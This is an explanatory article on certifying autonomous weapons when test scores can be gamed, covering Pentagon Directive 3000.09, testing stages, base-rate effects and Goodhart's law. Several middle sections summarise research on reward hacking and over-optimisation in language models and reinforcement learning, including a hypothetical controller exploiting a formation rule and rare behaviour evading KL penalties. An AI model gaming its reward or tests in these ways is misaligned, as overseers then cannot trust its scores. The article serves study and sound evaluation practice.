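# Certifying autonomous weapons when performance metrics can be gamed

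## What is certified when an autonomous weapon is certified?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and newer designs use machine learning to recognise targets. Before a force fields such a weapon, someone has to certify it, which means formally judging, based on evidence, that it will do what commanders intend and that the force may use it for stated tasks under stated conditions.

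Much of the evidence consists of test scores. A test score is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal nobody can measure directly, here the weapon's conduct in a future battle. Proxies are unavoidable, and many are good. Problems arise when a contractor's payment, a programme's survival or a training algorithm's next adjustment depends on the score, because there are usually ways to raise it without improving the weapon. Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in the performance it stands for, whether or not anyone intends it.

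Outsiders can follow the American system more closely than most because the Pentagon publishes its main directive and test guidebooks. The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War, a secondary name based on a September 2025 executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### The select-and-engage test

The governing American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it picks and attacks targets without further action by the operator, even if a person is watching and can call it off. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person picks the individual target, or a discrete group such as one particular flight of aircraft, and the weapon only finds its way there.

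The Congressional Research Service notes that this classification is based on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. Its primer also matches the categories to phrases common in public debate. A human "in the loop" selects the targets, a human "on the loop" monitors the weapon and can halt it, and when the human is "out of the loop", the weapon runs without human target selection or monitoring. The 2023 version of the directive replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator", but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the newer text defines an operator as a person, so the test is the same.

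The US Navy's Phalanx easily passes the test. It is a radar-directed 20-millimetre gun that defends a ship by firing at anti-ship missiles in the last seconds of their flight. In automatic mode, the radar searches, a computer picks out objects whose speed and course fit an incoming missile, and the gun fires without waiting for an order, because a sailor could hardly react in time. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and can stop it. The gun is autonomous even though its rule for choosing targets uses only a few numbers about motion.

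A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. One with a camera and a neural network that recognises armoured vehicles could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. If an operator studies the video and chooses the tank, the munition is semi-autonomous, however much recognition software it carries. If the operator draws a box on a map and sends the munition to hit any tank of a certain model inside it, the munition is autonomous, because under the Department of Defense directive a model of tank does not count as a specific target group. The directive also classes the munition as semi-autonomous if the operator has located a particular tank formation, launches the munition to lock on only after it arrives, and relies on tactics to make it likely that nothing else is in the seeker's view. The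 hardware and software could be identical in all three cases, so a commander would learn little from a certificate that covered the munition but not how a unit will use it.

What counts as "the weapon" is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of sensors, software and shooters that runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If software elsewhere in the network selects the targets, trials of the munition alone test the wrong component. The military's plans lean in this direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, although a Pentagon official told reporters that its AI does not currently select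 or strike targets autonomously. The directive's definition may change soon, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days in June 2026, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

### Who tests and who decides

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a finished system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended purpose in its intended setting. Suppose the specification requires the loitering munition to recognise twelve vehicle types in daylight from two kilometres. A munition that does so passes verification, but it fails validation if the enemy moves at night or drapes its vehicles in netting. Further checks against the specification will not reveal the problem.

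Testing comes in stages that only roughly match those two questions. The contractor tests its own product. Developmental testing, which government teams also carry out, looks for faults and checks progress against specifications while there is still time to change the design. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to find out whether it works in its mission. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds testing after acceptance, since software keeps changing in service. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, sets out the basic method used at every stage. Testers identify the tasks the system will perform, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those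 outcomes, and pick test points that support inferences across those conditions. All four steps involve choices, and people who want a programme to score well have an interest in how each choice is made.

The people who test the weapon are mostly not the people who approve it. Under the Department of Defense directive, the military service that owns the programme carries out both developmental and operational testing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees and evaluates the developmental testing. The operational test office (the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) approves operational test plans for major programmes and others it oversees, and judges whether those programmes met its standards for rigorous and realistic testing.

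A small group of senior officials approves autonomous weapons at two stages, before formal development and before fielding. Formal development begins when a programme moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product. Before then, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The operational test office has a representative on the working group that supports these officials, but it has no vote. Some autonomous weapons skip this senior review and go through ordinary acquisition channels, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack. This exemption covers the Phalanx but not a loitering munition that hunts tanks.

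The senior officials approve a weapon together with an account of its use. A modified version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier review. That list is a fair description of what is certified. A score such as "95% correct" has no meaning until someone states which software achieved it, against which targets, in what surroundings and with what opposition.

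### From a commander's intent to a test score

The score on a test report is several steps removed from what a commander wants. The commander's aim implies an outcome for the mission, officials write requirements meant to produce that outcome, testers choose metrics for the requirements, and trials yield scores on those metrics.

Middleton (2021), in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, illustrates the losses with an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that travels with a crewed force, warns it of threats and jams enemy electronics. The commander's intent is that the force should arrive intact. When officials restate this as a mission outcome, they lose part of it, because intent includes much that no one spells out, such as not blocking the only road or not giving away the column's position with needless transmissions. A soldier knows from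 experience to avoid these mistakes. As Middleton observes, autonomy removes the operator's experience from the control of the system, so judgement and tactics have to become part of the machine, and somebody has to write them down.

A requirement can be too vague to test, or specific enough to test but still possible to meet while failing the mission. Middleton's example of a weak requirement is that the vehicle shall keep its assigned formation position for 95% of manoeuvre operations. Nobody could test that without knowing what the position is and how far the vehicle can stray before it counts as out of position. In the improved version, the vehicle must stay 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres ahead or behind, and must start and stop within 10 seconds of it. This is far better for testing and for holding a contractor to account. But if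 the nearest friendly vehicle breaks down, the unmanned vehicle can stop within 10 seconds, stay within the required distances, and still fail its mission because the rest of the column drives on without protection. Another clause could cover that case, but further clauses would be needed for other cases like it.

Real programmes have more basic problems. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are commonly too broad, too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey of officials on 10 military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Four of the officials reported that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The sample is small,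 since there are more than 300 projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage. Still, a test against requirements that leave out the department's stated aims cannot show whether a system meets those aims.

The next link is the choice of metric. Defence testers distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance describes what the system itself does, such as its speed, its range, or how accurately it holds formation. A measure of effectiveness describes the military effect of using the system in its expected environment, alongside the other forces and equipment the mission involves. For the unmanned vehicle, Middleton suggests recording the actual distances to the nearest friendly vehicle over time as a measure of performance. The corresponding measure of effectiveness is the distance between the vehicle's position and the best position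 for jamming the threats actually present. Two vehicles could hold formation equally well but differ greatly in how much protection they gave.

Measures of effectiveness reflect the commander's intent more closely, but they are harder to obtain and depend on more assumptions. Someone has to calculate the best jamming position before measuring the distance from it, and any error in that calculation carries into the score. Middleton also recommends that measures be specific to one capability and easy to obtain. This is sound advice for finding faults, but it encourages testers to use measures of performance, which are further from what the commander cares about.

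Even a well-chosen metric can mislead because of how testers summarise it. The percentage of mission time a vehicle spends in position does not show how far it strayed or why. A vehicle that correctly leaves its position to avoid a ditch scores lower on that measure. Middleton proposes recording the vehicle's perceived position alongside its actual one, so that engineers can tell whether it misjudged where it was or had a reason to be elsewhere.

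The last link, from the metric to the score, leaves out every situation the trials did not include. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, also written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that mission-level measures and "black box" tests, which observe only inputs and outputs, cannot by themselves validate a complex machine's decisions. This is because the number of possible combinations of sensor inputs, memory contents and mission contexts is astronomically large, and because nobody knows how often each kind of situation will occur. The second reason seems much stronger, since sampling can work even when the number of possibilities is very large. A pollster needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one, but does need to know whom to sample, and a weapons tester has no list of the situations that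 the next war will produce. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers need to see inside the decision process to tell faulty perception from faulty reasoning or a bad choice of action.

### What a recognition score means

The mix of objects that a weapon will meet is the simplest example of this missing knowledge. Suppose a recogniser labels each object in view as military or civilian. Its detection rate is the share of military objects that it labels military, and its false-alarm rate is the share of civilian objects that it labels military. Its precision is the share of objects labelled military that are military. A commander about to release the weapon probably cares most about precision, because it gives the chance that whatever the weapon attacks is a proper target.

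Suppose the recogniser correctly classifies 95% of military objects and 95% of civilian ones. On a test set that is half military and half civilian, its precision is also 95%. In a district where one object in 100 is military, the same recogniser, with the same error rates, has a precision of about 16%. Of 10,000 objects there, 100 are military and it flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 civilian objects, which is 495, so only 95 of the 590 objects it labels "military" are military.

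| Share of objects that are military | Military objects flagged, per 10,000 objects | Civilian objects flagged, per 10,000 objects | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of objects that are military (the base rate), precision equals *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). To restore 95% precision at a base rate of 1% with the same detection rate, the recogniser would have to mislabel only about one civilian object in 2,000, instead of the current one in 20.

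The calculation assumes that the weapon attacks whatever it flags and, optimistically, that its error rates in the field match those in the test. A search area chosen with good intelligence, or an operator who checks each target, would improve the odds that an attacked object is a real target. The setting matters just as much. During a missile attack, most fast objects on a collision course with a warship are missiles, so the Phalanx works at a high base rate. The same gun in automatic mode under a busy peacetime air route would encounter a very different mix of objects.

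Whoever chooses the test mix can therefore change the precision substantially without changing the recogniser. Overall accuracy, the share of all objects labelled correctly, also depends on the mix. Where one object in 100 is military, a program that labels everything civilian is 99% accurate but detects no military objects. Detection and false-alarm rates do not depend on the mix in this way, but engineers can trade one for the other. Most recognisers give each object a number, higher for a closer resemblance to a target, and engineers set the threshold above which it counts as one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a programme judged on detection alone can improve its score by accepting more false alarms. Conversely, a programme judged only on unintended engagements could get a perfect score with a weapon that never fires. The Department of Defense directive addresses this in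 its definition of failure, which cautions that minimising failure does not mean driving risk to its lowest level by never engaging targets.

### Three sources of gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. Theorists have since formalized several varieties of it. For certification, it is more useful to know who or what is gaming the measure, because the signs and remedies differ in each case.

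People can game a metric on purpose. A contractor can train a recogniser on images from the range where the government will test it. A programme office can schedule trials in clear weather, or report precision from a balanced test set to readers who will assume it holds in combat. Little of this has to involve lying. Each choice may have a respectable justification, such as safety or cost, which the person making it may half believe.

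Scores can also drift upwards without anyone trying to mislead, so looking for misconduct would not reveal the problem. Suppose an office tries twenty versions of a recogniser on the same few hundred images and keeps the one with the highest score. That score probably reflects luck as well as quality, and so overstates how well the version will do on new images. The same selection happens across an industry when designs that suit the standard test win funding and the others disappear.

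The remaining source is the learning algorithm. Training adjusts a system's internal settings to raise a numerical score, and it will strengthen any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that no designer intended. If the unmanned vehicle's controller learned by trial and error, with a reward for every minute in formation, training could well favour a controller that follows the slowest truck in the column, because the requirement refers to the nearest friendly vehicle and the slowest truck is the easiest to keep station with. Milder forms of this problem can arise without such a loophole. Porter and colleagues warn that over-optimising a decision system for one task can improve its performance on that task but cause problems that appear only later, when the force tries to upgrade the system or move it to a related task. They recommend that testers measure flexibility as well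 as performance.

All of this can easily happen in one programme. Training fits the algorithm to the test, the office keeps the version that fits best, and the contractor, with a delivery date approaching, has little reason to ask why the results look so good.

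## Why does a measure fail once it becomes a target?

Goodhart's law began as an offhand joke about monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply, relying on statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy, and those relationships broke down. Charles Goodhart recalled, in an account reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would probably have weakened them anyway. Remarkably, though, the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that officials had chosen as targets. Goodhart therefore suggested, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, that statistical patterns tend to break down when people put pressure on them to control something.

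The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave a similar warning about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He may well have preceded Goodhart, since he had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell warned that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's version does not include the distortion of the activity. In a weapons programme, test-range scores would be inflated, and the weapon would also get worse because engineers would spend their time on whatever raises those scores.

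### Four varieties

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which the relationship between a measure and a goal breaks down: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples come mostly from schools, windmills and public policy, but all four mechanisms are easy to imagine in the testing of a loitering munition.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variety. When an office keeps the best of twenty recognisers, the winning score is partly luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, since it occurs whenever someone uses an imperfect measure to make a choice.

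In extremal Goodhart, optimizing a measure pushes it to values where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose that in early trials every version of the munition takes between three and ten seconds to choose a target, and the faster versions also choose better, perhaps because better software also runs faster. The office makes decision time a target, and the contractor cuts it to half a second, which leaves too few camera frames to distinguish a tank from a combine harvester. The early data were accurate but covered only decisions of three to ten seconds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases like this one, where a simple rule was always an approximation, from cases where the relationship itself changes at some boundary. That change may come from the instrument, such as a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, or from the underlying process,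 as when wind speed stops following its usual pattern of variation with height above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure, or on a step between the goal and the measure. Operators who supervise the munition can abort an attack. They presumably do so less often when the munition chooses its targets well, because they come to trust it, so a low abort rate is decent evidence of good targeting. But if the office trains operators to trust the munition, or moves the abort button to a submenu, the abort rate will fall without any improvement in targeting.

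The adversarial variety involves other people with aims of their own. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent finds out which metric a regulator will use and arranges the options accordingly. Suppose a contractor has several designs and tunes only the more profitable ones to the sandy background of the government's test range. The government picks the top scorer and so ends up with a profitable design, although profit and score were unrelated before the tuning. The incentives a regulator sets can also cause the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. A bonus for every decoy the munition ignores would give the contractor a reason to supply unconvincing decoys.

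The enemy will also try to game the recogniser, and cares about what it responds to rather than its score. If the munition finds tanks by their hot engines, a plywood tank with a heater inside will attract it, even if it did well against real tanks in trials.

### How much of the winner's lead is error?

The regressional case has an exact solution. Write a candidate's score as *P* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value and *E* is an error that averages zero and does not depend on *V*. Assume that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *m* be the average true value in the pool of candidates, and let var(·) stand for variance, the usual measure of spread. Define

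*k* = var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)).

Now split a candidate's true lead over the average, *V* − *m*, into two parts: *k*(*P* − *m*) and a remainder. The covariance of *V* with *P* is var(*V*), because *E* is independent of *V*, and the variance of *P* is var(*V*) + var(*E*). The covariance of the remainder with *P* is therefore var(*V*) − *k*(var(*V*) + var(*E*)), which is zero. For quantities that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so knowing the score gives no information about the remainder, which averages zero. The expected true value given the score is then

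*m* + *k*(*P* − *m*).

The best guess at a candidate's true lead is its apparent lead multiplied by *k*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the same formula and shows that it is also a close approximation when the error is not normally distributed but stays within narrow limits.

Suppose ten candidate recognisers are drawn from a pool whose true detection rates average 60%, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 percentage points. The test error also has a standard deviation of 3 points, about what chance would produce if each candidate faced 270 targets. The two variances are equal, so *k* is one half. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score therefore averages about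 66.5%, but the winner's true rate averages about 63.3%, so about half of its apparent 6.5-point lead over the pool average is error.

Using the flawed test to choose a recogniser was still worthwhile. A recogniser picked at random would average 60%, and one picked by a perfect test would average 64.6%. The flawed test achieved about 70% of that possible improvement, but it would be a mistake to put 66.5% on the certificate.

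Selection also weakens the correlation between score and value among the candidates selected. In this example the correlation is 0.71 across the whole pool but only about 0.38 within the top-scoring tenth, because those scores are so close together that error accounts for much more of the ordering. Scores can therefore predict little among the finalists even when nobody has cheated.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat, since Bayes' rule (the rule for combining new evidence with prior knowledge) supplies the correction. This is consistent with Manheim and Garrabrant's view that it is unavoidable, because testers can correct the estimate but cannot recover the better candidate they passed over. The correction can also change which candidate ranks first. If one recogniser from this pool scores 68% on 40 targets and another scores 66% on 400,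 the formula gives expected true rates of about 61% and 63.6%, so the second is the better choice.

However, the correction depends on knowing the size of the error, which testers usually estimate from how much scores vary when they repeat a test. Repetition does not reveal an error that stays the same each time. A recogniser trained on pictures of the test range has the same unearned advantage in every test there, so testers will underestimate the error and the corrected score will still be too high.

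### When a few errors are very large

When errors are normally distributed, the winner's true value keeps rising as the search includes more candidates, although more slowly than its score. A few large errors can change that. Suppose one candidate in 200 has accidentally trained on the test images, which adds 30 points to its score and nothing to its true rate, while everything else stays the same.

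| Candidates tried | Winning score, normal error only | Winner's true rate, normal error only | Winning score, with leaks | Winner's true rate, with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.5% | 63.3% | 67.7% | 63.1% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 65.3% | 78.5% | 63.3% |
| 1,000 | 73.8% | 66.9% | 94.4% | 62.3% |

With ten candidates, the leak hardly matters, because 19 searches in 20 contain no leaked candidate. A search of 1,000 contains about five leaked candidates, and one of them almost always wins. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the average winning score by 16 points but lowers the true rate by one point, so anyone who saw only the scores would think the wider search had worked much better.

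The leak in this example has a fixed size, so a wider search would eventually begin to find better recognisers among the leaked ones. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a wider search always has a chance of finding a bigger error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Losses from natural disasters are often heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

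In one of the models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a selector accepts only options whose score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. The score is the sum of true value and error, which are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of the whole pool. If the error has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. The results differ because an extreme score usually needs a contribution from both parts when both are light-tailed, but when one is heavy-tailed, a single extreme value usually accounts for nearly all of the score.

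A measure can become worse than useless once it is a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points to the benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out these cases without assuming that error and goal are independent. Kwa and colleagues, whose more optimistic theorems rely on that assumption, concede that it is often false in practice.

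Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a common safeguard in machine learning, which penalises a system for behaving differently from an earlier, trusted version. The difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the two versions are to take each action. They prove that under heavy-tailed error this penalty can fail completely, because a system can get an enormous average score from something it does extremely rarely, and rare behaviour adds almost nothing to the divergence. Anyone who certifies an updated weapon because it acts like the approved one 99.9% of the time should worry about the same problem.

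Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed error in two openly available networks that score chatbot answers. One network's scores for 16,000 answers from a language model were roughly normally distributed, and an automated search for text with extremely high scores found none that would make the exploit worthwhile. This is mildly reassuring, but the study covers only two fairly small networks and measures their scores, not the errors in them. A detection rate cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because it cannot exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded scores for that reason, but the leaked recognisers in the table caused harm at detection rates well below 100%.

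### Experiments on over-optimisation

The best-known measurements come from chatbots. Developers show people pairs of answers, train a network called a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score higher on the reward model. Gao and colleagues tested how far this could go before the answers got worse. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

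They then optimised against each proxy using two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to earn more reward. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much like an office choosing among *n* recognisers. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

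The gain in gold score under best-of-*n* followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced this decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

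Independent normal error can only slow the rise of the true score, so something else must have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They did not expect adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. In weapons testing, the equivalent is the difference between the most realistic trial available and a war.

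Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same type of curve to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how common the rise and fall is outside language. They built thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids with cliffs, randomly generated mazes of states and branching trees. In each world they drew a true reward at random, created a series of proxies increasingly different from it, and optimised the proxies with increasing force. True reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, so the drop was common but not the usual result. That percentage depends on the worlds and rewards the researchers sampled, so it is not an estimate for weapons.

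Their explanation of the drop is geometric. They describe each possible way of behaving by how often it takes each action in each situation. These descriptions fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving towards the proxy also improves the true reward at first. Eventually the path reaches a face, which represents a limit, and can only continue along it. Doing so still raises the proxy but may now lower the true reward. A munition scored on vehicles examined per minute would follow the same pattern. Better software might at first improve both its speed and its judgement, but once the onboard computer is fully occupied, the munition can examine more vehicles only by looking at each one less carefully.

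The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, training should end when the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below a threshold that depends on that limit. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but stopping early forfeited between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a trustworthy limit on the angle, which has to come from expert judgement or some other better measure of the true goal. A cautious tester would often accept the lost reward, but a programme office competing for funds might not.

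### How far can a score be pushed?

These experiments did not establish how much optimisation a given amount of evidence can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Raising *K* beyond about log *M* brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

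To test this, they used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation when no noise was added to the gold model's judgements. The data clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to *M* or to its square root. They distinguish less well between log *M* and the square root of log *M*, particularly for the smallest proxies, but returns diminish sharply in either case. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40%.

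The same law also has a more encouraging implication. In best-of-*n* selection the divergence is roughly log *n*, so the number of candidates one can usefully compare grows roughly in proportion to the data behind the score. An office that wants to try ten times as many recognisers needs roughly ten times as much data. However, the theory assumes that true values are independent and normally distributed, so it does not cover heavy-tailed errors.

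The conclusions are far more pessimistic for very capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes, however the agent achieves them. The paper proves that under certain conditions such an agent, if sufficiently capable, will produce a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, whereas an extremely competent robot with the wrong goal could rearrange the world to achieve that goal. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

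The proof assumes that competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal would turn out far worse than aimless behaviour. This seems plausible for an agent with many options, such as the software agent running an electricity grid in one of the paper's examples. It is less obviously true of a munition that can only circle, dive or return. Still, the result is a reason to be suspicious of treating a more capable system as safer to certify on the same test.

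Ordinary selection is enough to make a measure fail, even when the system has no information about the test's weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains how an evaluator's error that is rare in the original system can become common because the process keeps whatever scores highest. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a small example from legal questions, in which training on surface features of good answers produced long, jargon-filled answers that never committed to a conclusion.

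### When a proxy stays useful

A score can still be useful after it becomes a target. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that all metrics decay under sufficient optimisation pressure, but it calls measurement unstable rather than useless. The word "sufficient" matters, because a flawed measure can still help under weaker pressure. In the ten-recogniser example, the imperfect test gained most of what a perfect one would have. Most of the runs by Karwowski and colleagues showed no drop, and the chatbots studied by Gao and colleagues got better before they got worse. Campbell did not want to abandon flawed measures either. In the same paper he praised psychologists for recognising degrees of validity between worthlessness and perfection, and for using measures critically though they knew them to be partly biased.

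*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a measure can survive heavy optimisation without being accurate, as long as it ranks the options correctly. A test that subtracts ten points from every recogniser's score will still identify the best recogniser, but it would mislead an official who has to decide whether the best is good enough. Certification requires that decision, so it needs scores that are accurate as well as correctly ranked.

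When a measure ranks candidates imperfectly, mild selection usually still helps if the errors are modest and similar in size across candidates. The number of candidates must also be small relative to the amount of evidence behind each score and the rarity of serious errors. In the table above, a leak in one candidate in 200 was harmless in a search of ten but decisive in a search of 1,000. The winning candidate should also resemble those originally used to check how score relates to performance. If every recogniser in that check took more than three seconds to decide, the check is poor evidence about one that takes half a second.

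Those conditions deal with chance and extrapolation. People are harder to allow for, because officials may see only a small part of the selection that has taken place. The government compares three munitions, but each contractor may have discarded hundreds of versions before submitting one, and training each version involved millions of small adjustments to raise a similar score. It also matters whether raising the score is easier than improving the weapon. If tuning a recogniser to the test range takes a week and making it work in fog takes two years, a contractor under pressure will be tempted to tune it to the range.

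Most remedies in recent machine-learning research optimise less or check more. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that stop training when there are signs of over-optimisation or limit how much the proxy influences a choice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible proxies, so that exploiting the quirks of any one gains little. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small number of samples, checked against the true measure or a good substitute, to decide how much weight to give the proxy.

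The last of these is probably the most practical for weapons, since even a few expensive trials can show whether higher scores on the cheap test still go with better performance. But the trials have to include the highest-scoring candidates. A check on average candidates would have missed the flaw in the leaky test, because only 1 in 200 of them exploited the leak.

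## Have weapons passed tests that did not show they worked?

Militaries had trouble with misleading test results long before weapons contained neural networks. Three American programmes from the 1980s are well documented because Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), investigated all of them. They were an anti-aircraft gun, an armoured troop carrier and an experimental missile interceptor. Officials could present each programme's test results as good news, but the results established less than they seemed to. Fraud was not the main reason, although the interceptor programme at one stage planned to fake a hit.

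### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York to defend front-line troops against helicopters and ground-attack jets. It had a crew of three and two 40-millimetre guns, which a computer aimed using radar. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and to have the first in service within six and a half years. Comparable Army weapons took nearly twelve on average. To save time, the Army postponed much of the testing until after production had begun. The Army's 1981 contract with the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, included options to buy three batches at fixed prices. It had to take up each option by a set date, regardless of how well the gun was working, and it took up the first two partly to keep the prices.

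The contract required Ford Aerospace to correct any failure to meet the technical specifications in a controlled test, without raising its price. This warranty did not cover performance in realistic combat trials. In the controlled test, which ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications, or 87%. That percentage gives every specification the same weight, but Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. These included the lack of a sound to warn the driver that the turret was turning and a power system that averaged 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260.

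In June 1985 the Army fired the gun, also called DIVAD, at remote-controlled aircraft in New Mexico, and Ford Aerospace announced that the gun had destroyed six of seven jets and all three helicopters. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985) reported that John Krings, the director of the new operational test office, had written to Congressman Denny Smith of Oregon that the targets could not manoeuvre or hover. Smith complained that an Army video showed far more than 18 passes by the drones, and that two guns took part in each test.

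The number of passes makes a large difference. As an invented example, suppose two guns together have a 30% chance of downing a drone on each pass, which requires only about a 16% chance from each gun. If the drone makes up to six passes, the chance of downing it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, which is close to the advertised six out of seven. A real attacker would be unlikely to make so many passes.

GAO's report records that the gun's radar fell short of its specifications for finding and tracking targets. Popular accounts often add that the Army fitted targets with reflectors to strengthen their radar echo, but the report does not mention reflectors, so that claim is best treated as an allegation.

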